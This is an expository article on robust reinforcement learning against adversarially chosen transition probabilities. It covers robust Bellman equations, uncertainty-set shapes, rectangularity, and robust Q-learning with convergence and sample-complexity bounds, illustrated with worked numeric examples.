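# Robust reinforcement learning against adversarial environments: value-based and policy-based methods and their guarantees

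## Reinforcement learning when the environment may work against the agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward. Over many steps, the agent looks for a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Most agents train in one environment, often a simulator, and are then used in another. Performance can drop significantly if the simulator differs from the real environment or if the real environment changes over time, as Wang and Zou (2021) point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. Robust reinforcement learning prepares the agent for the worst environment within a stated range, as if an opponent chose how the environment responds.

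### A machine with two speeds

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier.

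Suppose an agent operates a machine that is either working or broken. While the machine works, the agent can run it fast for a reward of 1 per step, or slowly for 0.6. Once the machine breaks, it stays broken and earns nothing. In the simulator where the agent trains, the machine never breaks at either speed. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. We can interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops at each step (an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, 2026), so the agent plans for about 100 steps.

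A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value function gives the expected discounted reward from each starting state:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[r(s_t,a_t) \mid s_0 = s\big].$$

Running fast forever is worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, and running slow forever is worth 60. The Q-function answers a slightly different question: what is it worth to take action $a$ now and follow the policy afterwards? For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

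$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q^*(s',b),$$

which splits the future into one reward now and the average value of wherever the agent lands. In the simulator $Q^*(\text{working},\text{fast})$ is 100. The entry for slow is 99.6, because a single slow step costs only 0.4 if the agent runs fast from then on. An agent that has the correct Q-function needs nothing else: in each state it picks the action with the highest entry.

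### Learning the values from experience

If the agent knew the transition probabilities, it could solve the Bellman equation by computation. Q-learning does without them. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after each observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big].$$

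The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the new observation moves the old estimate. The update uses a single next state in place of the average in the Bellman equation, which makes each update noisy but correct on average. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state while $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to $Q^*$.

Large problems have too many states for a table. Policy gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and climb the slope of its expected discounted reward $J(\theta)$:

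$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Actions with higher Q-values get a stronger push towards being chosen again. The agent estimates the expectation from trajectories that it produces itself.

Both methods are model-free, which means that the agent stores no table of transition probabilities. A model-based method first learns a model of the environment from data and then uses it to optimise the policy (Rigter, 2022, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). Model-free methods can need much less memory. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a Q-table has 10,000 entries, while a transition table has 10 million because it also needs an entry for every possible next state. Both methods can also run online, which means that the agent learns from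 its own experience and can gather more, while an offline method learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions.

### A small change with a large cost

Suppose the agent has learned perfectly in the simulator, and so runs the machine fast. The real machine turns out to break with probability $q$ at each fast step. The value of always running fast is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)},$$

which is 100 for $q = 0$, about 50 for a breakage rate of 1%, and about 34 for 2%. A change of one percentage point in one transition probability has halved the policy's value. Running slow would still have earned 60. More training in the simulator would not have helped either, since the agent's Q-function was already exactly right for the simulator.

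Some small changes do much less damage. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, the other action has the odds reversed, and both states lead straight back to the start. The best action changes as $p$ crosses one half, but an agent that keeps the old action just past that point loses almost nothing, because each bad draw loses the agent one reward before it starts again. The fast policy is fragile because the machine never restarts, so at every step the agent runs a slight risk of a loss it cannot undo.

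This sensitivity motivated much of the theory. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, aimed to reduce the effect of ambiguous transition probabilities on the optimal policy. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) noted that estimates of these probabilities are far from accurate in many practical problems.

### The robust value and its Bellman equation

Call the transition probabilities of the training environment the nominal model. The designer surrounds it with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of transition probabilities that the agent should be ready for. Such sets come in several shapes, and a number, the radius, fixes their size. The robust value of a policy is its expected discounted reward under the worst member of the set:

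$$v^{\pi}_{\text{rob}}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} v^{\pi}_{P}(s),$$

where $v^{\pi}_{P}$ is the policy's value function when the transition probabilities are $P$.

A policy's worst-case model is the member of the set in which it earns the least. If the real environment lies in the set, the policy earns at least its robust value. When the designer builds the set from data and it contains the true transition probabilities with a probability of, say, 95%, the best robust policy earns at least its robust value with at least that probability. Grand-Clément leaves this statistical version of the guarantee as an exercise.

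If the machine's breakage rate at high speed can lie anywhere between 0 and 2%, and slow running is always safe, the robust value is about 34 for running fast and 60 for running slow, so the robust agent runs slow. If the simulator was right, the agent then earns 60 when it could have earned 100. Rigter counts this as a shortcoming of the worst-case approach, which can give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. The agent's choice depends on how wide the designer makes the range. Slow running is better only when the breakage rate exceeds about 0.67%, so with a range from 0 to 0.5% the robust agent would run fast.

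To find the best robust policy without comparing all policies one by one, the agent needs a counterpart of the Bellman equation. It has the same form as before, except that the lowest expected next value the uncertainty set allows replaces the ordinary one:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \max_b Q(s',b).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the allowed distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The equation assumes a rectangular set, in which the adversary chooses a distribution separately for each state and action. Iyengar proved that all the main results of ordinary dynamic programming have robust counterparts under a rectangularity condition. In the machine example, the solution gives the working state a value of 60. The robust Q-value there is 60 for slow and $1 + 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 60 \approx 59.2$ for fast.

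### Why repeated application converges

Suppose the agent knows the uncertainty set. It can then start from any guess, put the guess into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. This settles down because each round shrinks errors. Write $v(s)$ for $\max_b Q(s,b)$ and take two guesses $u$ and $v$ that differ by at most $d$ in every state. Under any single distribution $p$, their average next values differ by at most $d$. The lowest averages over the set then also differ by at most $d$, and so do the maxima over actions. The discount multiplies the gap by $\gamma$. If $T$ stands for one round of the procedure,

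$$\max_s |Tu(s) - Tv(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |u(s) - v(s)|.$$

A map with this property is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and after $n$ rounds the distance to that point is at most $\gamma^n$ times the starting distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound halves about every 69 rounds.

In the machine example, the procedure starts with a value of zero in both states. For the first 31 rounds, the fast action looks better because the estimated future value of a working machine is too low to make it worth protecting. Once the estimate passes about 20.2, the 2% risk of losing the machine outweighs the extra 0.4 of reward, so the slow action becomes the better choice and the estimate climbs towards 60.

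The contraction argument does not use rectangularity. Grand-Clément notes that the procedure converges for any compact uncertainty set, but without rectangularity its limit may not be the robust value of any policy. Even when convergence is fast, every round solves a minimisation over the uncertainty set, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that this step can take too much computation for practical use.

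### A game against nature

The minimum inside the maximum can be read as a game between two players. The agent chooses actions to raise the total reward, and an opponent, traditionally called "nature", chooses transition probabilities to lower it. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the order of play for a rectangular set. The agent picks an action, nature sees it and picks a distribution from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. The best robust policy is the agent's equilibrium strategy in this game.

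At an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its choice alone. For the machine, one equilibrium pairs slow running with a breakage rate of 2% at high speed. Given that rate, the agent does best to run the machine slowly. Nature then gains nothing by changing the rate, because it applies only at high speed. The risk of a breakdown determines the policy even though the breakdown never happens.

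In some definitions, nature chooses one set of transition probabilities and keeps it permanently, while in others, including Wang and Zou's, it chooses again at every step. Grand-Clément shows that choosing again at every step does not make nature a stronger opponent for compact rectangular sets in which the choice is separate for each state and action. A stationary policy has the same worst-case value against both opponents, and the same stationary policy can be optimal against both.

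Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Satia and Lave noted the resemblance between these games and robust Markov decision processes in 1973, in what Grand-Clément identifies as the first paper on the latter. Wang and Zou trace the modern framework to Bagnell and colleagues in 2001, to Nilim and El Ghaoui, and to Iyengar, whose report appeared as a journal article, Iyengar (2005). A recent complexity analysis, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026), treats the contraction as a standard result and credits it to Iyengar. Sign conventions vary across this literature. Wang and Zou, for example, minimise costs, so their worst case is a maximum where the formulas above have a minimum.

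### Which adversary this is

An environment adversary, real or imagined, changes how the environment responds to the agent's actions, within stated limits. Often it only represents what the designer doesn't know about the environment. In some methods, it is a second trained policy that disturbs the simulator.

Other adversaries do not change the environment's transitions. An attack on observations falsifies what the agent sees, so the agent acts on a wrong picture of the state. Grand-Clément notes that attacks on rewards are mathematically easier than attacks on transitions, because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the rewards but depends on products of transition probabilities. An attack on recorded data edits the stored transitions from which an agent learns, without changing the environment itself. A guarantee against an adversary that changes the environment does not automatically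 cover any of these attacks.

### Data from one model, values from another

The early theory assumed that the designer knows the uncertainty set in advance, so a computer can compute the minimum directly. A model-free agent does not know the set, because the set surrounds a nominal model whose probabilities the agent does not know. The agent must learn about the set and the best robust policy at the same time, from one stream of transitions.

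Those transitions come from the wrong distribution. Ordinary Q-learning works because the agent samples next states from the same distribution that the Bellman equation averages over. The robust equation averages over the worst-case model's distribution, which no environment lets the agent sample. In a million simulator steps, the agent never sees the machine break down, so the 2% risk enters the calculation only through the uncertainty set. The agent also cannot choose the worst-case model beforehand and train in it, because which next states are worst depends on the value estimates, and these change with every update.

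Wang and Zou call this the "off-transition-kernel" setting, by analogy with off-policy learning, in which an agent evaluates one policy using data from another. As in off-policy learning, training on mismatched data can become unstable and even diverge when an approximating function replaces the table of values.

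## Deciding what the adversary may change

Before the agent starts to learn, the designer fixes the uncertainty set by deciding how the adversary may alter a single transition, whether it may do so separately in every state, and how large the changes may be.

In a small example, one action in one state can lead to three next states, which the agent currently values at 10, 6 and 0. The nominal model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the nominal mean is $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 6 + 0.2 \cdot 0 = 6.8$. The robust Bellman equation replaces this mean with the lowest mean that the uncertainty set allows. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) collects formulas for this lowest mean under five common sets. Below, $p$ is the nominal distribution over next states, $q$ is any distribution over them, and $v$ is the vector of their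 values.

### Contamination and total variation

A contamination set contains every mixture $(1-R)p + Rq$, where $q$ can be anything. It describes an environment that usually behaves like the simulator but has a probability $R$, at each step, of doing something arbitrary: a gripper slips, or somebody bumps into the robot. The adversary spends its share on the worst next state, so the lowest mean is

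$$(1-R)\sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') + R \min_{s'} v(s').$$

With $R = 0.1$ this gives $0.9 \cdot 6.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 6.12$.

A total variation set contains every $q$ with $\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} |q(s') - p(s')| \le \sigma$. The adversary may move at most a share $\sigma$ of the probability, taking it from any next states and giving it to any others. This suits a simulator whose outcome probabilities are somewhat wrong in an unknown direction. The adversary takes from the best state and gives to the worst. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the mean falls to $4 + 1.8 + 0 = 5.8$. If $\sigma$ were larger than 0.5, the adversary would empty the best state and continue with the second best. A single formula covers both cases:

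$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{\sum_{s'} p(s')\min\big(v(s'),\eta\big) - \sigma\big(\eta - \min_{s'} v(s')\big)\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ ranges from the lowest value to the highest. The best $\eta$ is the value of the last state from which the adversary takes probability. Here it is 10, and the formula gives $6.8 - 0.1 \cdot 10 = 5.8$ again.

Every contamination set lies inside the total variation set of equal radius, because replacing a share $R$ of the distribution moves at most $R$ of the probability. The total variation set also contains distributions that the contamination set excludes. With $R = 0.1$, for example, it allows the best next state's probability to fall from 0.5 to 0.4, whereas contamination leaves each next state at least 90% of its nominal probability, which is 0.45 here. Total variation is therefore the more conservative choice at equal radius. Wang and Zou state the containment correctly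 but mistakenly call the total variation set the less conservative of the two.

Radii from different papers may also be on different scales. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) omits the factor ½, so its radius of 0.2 is $\sigma = 0.1$ here. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) and *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include the factor.

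### Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler

The chi-square set limits $\sum_{s'} (q(s')-p(s'))^2/p(s')$ to at most $\sigma$. Because of the division by $p$, the same change uses up more of the limit at a rare outcome than at a common one. As long as the radius is small enough, the lowest mean is the nominal mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') - \sqrt{\sigma \operatorname{Var}_p(v)}.$$

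In the example, the mean of the squared values is $0.5 \cdot 100 + 0.3 \cdot 36 = 60.8$, so the variance is $60.8 - 6.8^2 = 14.56$. A radius of 0.1 gives $6.8 - \sqrt{1.456} \approx 5.59$. Above a radius of about 1.42, this formula would require a negative probability for the best state. The general version replaces $v$ with $\min(v,\eta)$ in both terms and maximizes the result over $\eta$, much as for total variation.

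The Kullback-Leibler (KL) set limits $\sum_{s'} q(s')\log\big(q(s')/p(s')\big)$. This quantity measures how fast observations drawn from $q$ would reveal that they do not come from $p$, so the set contains environments that are hard to tell apart from the simulator. Its lowest mean is

$$\max_{\alpha>0}\Big\{-\alpha\log\sum_{s'} p(s')e^{-v(s')/\alpha} - \alpha\sigma\Big\}.$$

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-v(s')/\alpha}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. For a radius of 0.1, the best $\alpha$ is about 9.25, which makes the three multipliers 0.34, 0.52 and 1. The rescaled probabilities are about 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, and the mean drops to about 5.01.

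Chi-square and KL sets suit a simulator that produces the right outcomes with the wrong probabilities. An outcome with nominal probability zero stays at zero, however large the radius. The machine never breaks down in the simulator, so neither set includes breakdowns, and the robust agent would run the machine fast. Contamination and total variation sets allow breakdowns, but by default they also let the adversary move a robot to the other side of the building in one step. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by listing forbidden next states, whose probability the adversary must leave at zero.

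### Wasserstein sets

The four sets so far ignore how far apart the next states are. A Wasserstein set needs a distance $d$ between states, and it charges the adversary for the probability it moves times the distance it moves it. This fits small physical displacements, such as a drone that wind carries slightly off course. In the simplest version, the lowest mean is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\sigma + \sum_{s'} p(s')\min_{y}\big[v(y)+\lambda d(s',y)\big]\Big\}.$$

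Suppose the three next states lie in a row, one unit apart, with values 10, 6 and 0. For each unit of probability moved, the mean falls by 4 per unit of distance from the first state to the second, 6 from the second to the third, and 5 from the first to the third. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary therefore moves 0.1 from the middle state to the worst, which lowers the mean from 6.8 to 6.2. If every pair of states were one unit apart, the adversary would move 0.1 from the best state to the worst and lower the mean to 5.8, as under total variation.

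| Set, with radius 0.1 | Worst-case probabilities of the values 10, 6 and 0 | Lowest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein (states in a row) | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 6.20 |
| Contamination | 0.45, 0.27, 0.28 | 6.12 |
| Total variation | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.80 |
| Chi-square | 0.37, 0.32, 0.31 | 5.59 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.32, 0.30, 0.38 | 5.01 |

Contamination sets are contained in total variation sets, but the rest of this order has no general meaning because the radii measure different quantities. The Wasserstein radius, for example, changes with the unit of length.

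Kumar and colleagues derive how far the adversary can lower the mean when the set limits the size of $q - p$ in some norm and the radius is small enough to keep all probabilities valid. The lowest mean then equals the nominal mean minus the radius times a measure of how spread out the next values are. If the norm is the sum of absolute differences, this measure is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. In the example, a radius of 0.2 therefore lowers the mean by $0.2 \cdot 5 = 1$, which matches the total variation result. If all next states have the same value, the adversary cannot lower the mean, whatever the radius.

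### When the adversary chooses separately everywhere

These formulas concern one state and one action. The rectangular sets introduced earlier, also called (s,a)-rectangular, apply them to each state and action separately. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state may depend on each other. Pérez (2026) explains in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that restricting the adversary's choices makes the robust value less conservative but harder to compute.

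The earlier reversed-odds example, in which the two actions lead to the good state with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, illustrates the difference. Let the reward be 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and let $p$ range from 0 to 1. If the same $p$ governs both actions, the set is s-rectangular, and an agent that picks an action by flipping a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this guarantees a value of about 24.9. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can use a different $p$ for each action, so it can send both to the bad state and reduce the guaranteed value to zero.

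The agent needs the coin here because it could guarantee nothing by always taking the same action. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, there is always a best policy that does not randomise, so the agent can take the action with the highest robust Q-value. For s-rectangular sets, every best policy may have to randomise.

Linking the adversary's choices across states can also protect the agent. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and only its first reward counts. In the first state, its better action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble worth $2p-1$ on average. If both states share the same $p$, raising $p$ lowers the reward in the first state but increases the value of the gamble in the second. An agent that gambles half the time in the second state therefore earns $\tfrac12(1-p) + \tfrac14(2p-1)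 = \tfrac14$ on average for every $p$. If the adversary can choose $p$ separately for each state, it sets $p = 1$ in the first and $p = 0$ in the second. The agent then does best to refuse the gamble, and its guarantee is 0.

A third kind of set tries to build in common causes. In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a mixture of $r$ factors,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \phi_i(s,a)\, w_i(s'),$$

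with known weights $\phi_i$. The adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set, and that choice applies in all states. A patient's next state of health, for example, might come from a "recovering" or a "deteriorating" distribution, in proportions that depend on the current state and the treatment. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, present s- and r-rectangular sets as responses to the excessive caution of (s,a)-rectangular ones, and note that neither kind contains the other.

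For r-rectangular sets, though, the link between states does not reduce caution by itself. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, an r-rectangular set gives the same robust Bellman equation as the (s,a)-rectangular set obtained by dropping the link. Given the values $v$, the worst choice of each $w_i$ is the one with the lowest mean value. This choice is the same in every state, so having to make it only once does not weaken the adversary. Any reduction in caution has to come from the mixture itself, if it lets the designer use a narrower range for each state and action.

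### One unknown mass

Real uncertainty often comes from a few physical parameters. Suppose a delivery robot carries a load of unknown mass between 1 and 5 kilograms. The mass determines the transition probabilities in every state. A rectangular set that covers every possible mass also includes combinations of transition probabilities that no single mass could produce. The adversary can make the load 5 kilograms whenever the robot has to brake and 1 kilogram whenever a side wind hits it, and the agent gives up reward to prepare for both at once.

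*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) raises this objection for problems in which the same underlying factors drive the transitions in all states. *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Tirinzoni, Petrik and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports that rectangular sets often make policies too conservative in practice.

If the parameter is fixed, the agent can also learn it while acting. In the example with the reversed odds, suppose the designer knows that $p$ is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 and never changes. After one try the agent knows which, and can reach the good state every time from then on. This raises the guaranteed value from 24.9 to about 49.3. Grand-Clément uses the example to show that the best robust policy may need to remember the past. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot use what the agent learned from the first try, so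 a robot that could infer its load from the first few metres would need some form of memory to use that information.

### Why most methods still use rectangular sets

Without rectangularity, even computing the robust value of a given policy is NP-hard in general, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010). No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time. Kitamura and colleagues point out that approximating the value is also NP-hard.

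Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, that computing the robust value can be NP-hard when a rule links the adversary's choices in different states. The proof uses $n$ towns with one-way roads between them. The agent makes no decisions. It starts in its home town and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, under one rule that links all the towns: the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, just as those of the roads out of it do. Under this rule the agent takes at most $n$ steps on average to return home, so the robust value is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can push the value down to that number only if some route visits every town exactly once before returning home. Anyone who could compute the robust value could therefore decide whether such a route exists, which is a well-known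 NP-hard problem.

Pérez proves that a policy can be evaluated in polynomial time when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and defined by linear inequalities, as contamination and total variation sets are. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, solving a Bellman-type equation solves the robust problem only for s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets. Finding a good policy can be NP-hard.

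Applying the robust Bellman equation to a linked set still gives a valid guarantee, though it may be far too low. The equation treats the states as separate, so its solution is the best robust value for a larger, s-rectangular set. The policy that attains this value therefore earns at least that much under every member of the original set.

### Choosing the radius

The most direct way to choose a radius is to compare the simulator with the real system. Suppose engineers repeat the action from the running example 200 times on the real system and reach the three next states 80, 62 and 58 times. The frequencies are 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, against 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the simulator. Their total variation distance is $\tfrac12(0.10 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.10$, so a total variation set needs $R = 0.1$ to include the measured frequencies. A contamination set needs $R = 0.2$, because the best state's probability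 is a fifth lower than in the simulator. With these radii, the lowest mean is 5.8 under total variation and 5.44 under contamination. Contamination is therefore more cautious here, although it is less cautious than total variation when the radii are equal.

Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from its probability, gives a sampling error margin of about 0.11 for 200 trials and three next states at 95% confidence. The total variation radius should then be about 0.21. With 2,000 trials, the margin would shrink to about 0.035. If the 95% is to hold for 1,000 state-action pairs at once, with 200 trials each, the margin grows to about 0.17. Wiesemann and colleagues similarly build the whole uncertainty set as a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, given the observed history.

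Without data from the real system, the designer can vary the physical parameters in the simulator. The designer can run it with several loads between 1 and 5 kilograms, measure how much each next-state distribution changes, and use that to set a separate radius for each state and action.

When the radius is too small, the real environment lies outside the set and the lower bound does not apply. With a breakage range of 0 to 0.5%, for example, the agent that runs the machine fast has a guaranteed value of about 67, but it gets only 34 if the real rate is 2%.

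Wang, Velasquez and colleagues measured the opposite error. Their test robot collects empty cans and can either search for them or wait for someone to bring one. Searching on a low battery can leave it stranded. In training, a search succeeded with probability 0.5, and the robust methods used a radius of 0.4. The robust agents learned to wait when the battery was low, while ordinary Q-learning learned to search. Ordinary Q-learning earned more per step when the researchers changed the success probability slightly, and the robust agents earned more only under larger changes. The researchers found the same pattern in a stock-keeping task with shifted customer demand.

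Using one radius everywhere can also defeat the purpose of the set. If a contamination set has the same $R$ for all states and actions, the adversary's term in the robust Bellman equation is the constant $\gamma R \min_{s'} v(s')$, which cannot change which action is best. The rest of the equation is the ordinary problem with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$, so the agent becomes more short-sighted but no more careful about particular dangers. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, it plans for about 9 steps instead of 100. In the machine example, a uniform $R$ of 0.02 lets the adversary break the machine at low speed too. Running fast is then worth about 34 and running slow about 20, so the robust agent runs fast. It runs slow only if the designer sets the radius to 0.02 for high speed and zero for low speed.

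## Robust Q-learning with a table: the contamination set

When the adversary in a contamination set controls a transition, it always does the most harm by sending the agent to the state with the lowest value. Wang and Zou use this to make Q-learning robust by changing one line of the algorithm.

### The update

With the lowest mean for a contamination set filled in, the robust Bellman equation reads

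$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \gamma R \min_x V(x),$$

where $V(s) = \max_b Q(s,b)$ is the highest entry in the table for state $s$. The agent can compute the last term from its own table. Only the middle term contains the nominal probabilities $p$, which the agent doesn't know. Wang and Zou replace them with the crudest possible estimate. After the agent observes a transition to $s'$, the estimate puts all the probability on $s'$. The contamination set around this estimate has a lowest mean of $(1-R)V(s') + R\min_x V(x)$, so the update becomes

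$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma(1-R)V(s') + \gamma R \min_x V(x)\big].$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 0.1$. The agent receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state worth 10, the old entry is 5, and the worst state in the table is worth 0. The target in square brackets is $1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0 = 9.1$, and the new entry is halfway between 5 and 9.1, at 7.05. Ordinary Q-learning would use a target of 10 and set the new entry to 7.5. If the worst state were worth −10, the robust target would fall to 8.2 and the new entry to 6.6.

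### Why one transition is enough

A single next state is a poor estimate of a distribution, but the update only has to be right on average. Jiao and Li (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that in a robust problem, plugging in the observed next state generally gives an update that is wrong on average.

Contamination sets are an exception because their lowest mean is linear in $p$: it is the nominal mean times $1-R$, plus a term that doesn't depend on $p$. In the earlier example, the next states had values 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $R = 0.1$, and with 0 as the lowest value in the table, the three possible one-transition estimates are 9, 5.4 and 0. Their average is $0.5 \cdot 9 + 0.3 \cdot 5.4 = 6.12$, which equals the lowest mean of the contamination set. Averaging one-transition estimates fails for a total variation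 set of radius 0.1. The average is again 6.12, but the correct answer is 5.8, so the agent would underestimate how far the adversary can lower the mean.

The agent uses each transition once and then discards it. It stores one number per state and action, as in ordinary Q-learning. The only extra work is finding the lowest value. Each update changes a single entry, so the agent can keep the states in a partly sorted list and avoid searching the whole table at every step. For problems too large for a table, Wang and Zou also propose a robust temporal-difference method that estimates values from features of the states.

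The minimum is taken over the table's entries, though, and these may be wrong for states the agent has never visited. In the machine example, the simulator never produces a breakdown, so the entry for the broken machine keeps its initial value. That value happens to be correct if every entry starts at zero, but if every entry starts at 100, the update treats a breakdown as harmless. The simulator has to start some episodes with a broken machine so that the agent can learn what that state is worth.

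### Convergence

Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the optimal robust Q-function with probability 1 if the step sizes satisfy

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the agent correct an initial error of any size, and the second makes the noise die out. Step sizes of $1/t$ satisfy both. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must keep trying every action in every state.

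In the proof, each update is a step towards the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation, plus noise. The noise has mean zero, because the target is unbiased, and its variance is at most $\gamma^2(1-R)^2$ times the largest squared entry in the table. The right-hand side is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, so the table would converge to the fixed point without noise. By a standard result on stochastic approximation, it still converges with noise of this kind.

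The theorem holds for any discount factor below 1. An earlier model-free method, by Roy, Xu and Pokutta in 2017, required a condition that excludes discount factors close to 1, which tasks with long horizons need. Wang and Zou trace this condition to a simplification in the earlier method, which replaced the uncertainty set with one that no longer depended on the nominal model.

### How many transitions the agent needs

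Convergence in the limit says nothing about speed. For that, Wang and Zou bound the number of transitions after which, with high probability, every entry of the table is within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

Two quantities in the bound depend on how the agent behaves during training. If the behaviour policy runs for long enough in the nominal model, each state-action pair takes up a fixed share of the steps. The smallest share, $\mu_{\min}$, is at most one divided by the number of pairs, so the bound grows at least in proportion to the size of the table. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how quickly the initial state stops mattering. It is the number of steps after which the distribution of the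 current state is within a total variation distance of ¼ of the long-run distribution, whatever the initial state.

Suppose the table has 1,000 entries, the agent visits them equally often, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the mixing time is 1,000 steps. Values then lie between 0 and 100. For an error of 1, the first term is $10^3 \cdot 10^{10} = 10^{13}$ and the second is $10^8$. Ten trillion steps is impractical for a tabular method, so the bound is more useful for showing how the number of transitions scales than for planning a training run. The bound grows by a factor of four when the error is halved and by a factor of 32 when the planning horizon is doubled.

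Experiments also suggest that the bound is pessimistic. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same update to randomly generated mazes, in some cases starting from a table that a language model had predicted from a description of the maze. The actual error fell substantially faster than the bound. They restate the bound as the sum of an error that shrinks during training and one that remains because the step size is constant. The second can dominate and make the bound "overly conservative".

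Wang and Zou stress that their bound matches, up to a constant factor, the bound for ordinary Q-learning that they compared it with, so robustness did not seem to slow learning. But Jiao and Li cite a later analysis of ordinary Q-learning in which the first term has $(1-\gamma)^4$ in the denominator instead of $(1-\gamma)^5$, which makes the term 100 times smaller when $\gamma = 0.99$. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) still list the fifth power for contamination sets.

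### What the behaviour policy has to do

The bound assumes a fixed behaviour policy that makes the process uniformly ergodic, meaning that the influence of the starting state fades at a steady rate, whatever that state is. It also requires $\mu_{\min}$ to be above zero, so the policy must keep trying every action in every state, including actions that already look bad. The agent doesn't have to earn much reward during this, because the update learns about the best robust policy whatever policy collects the data.

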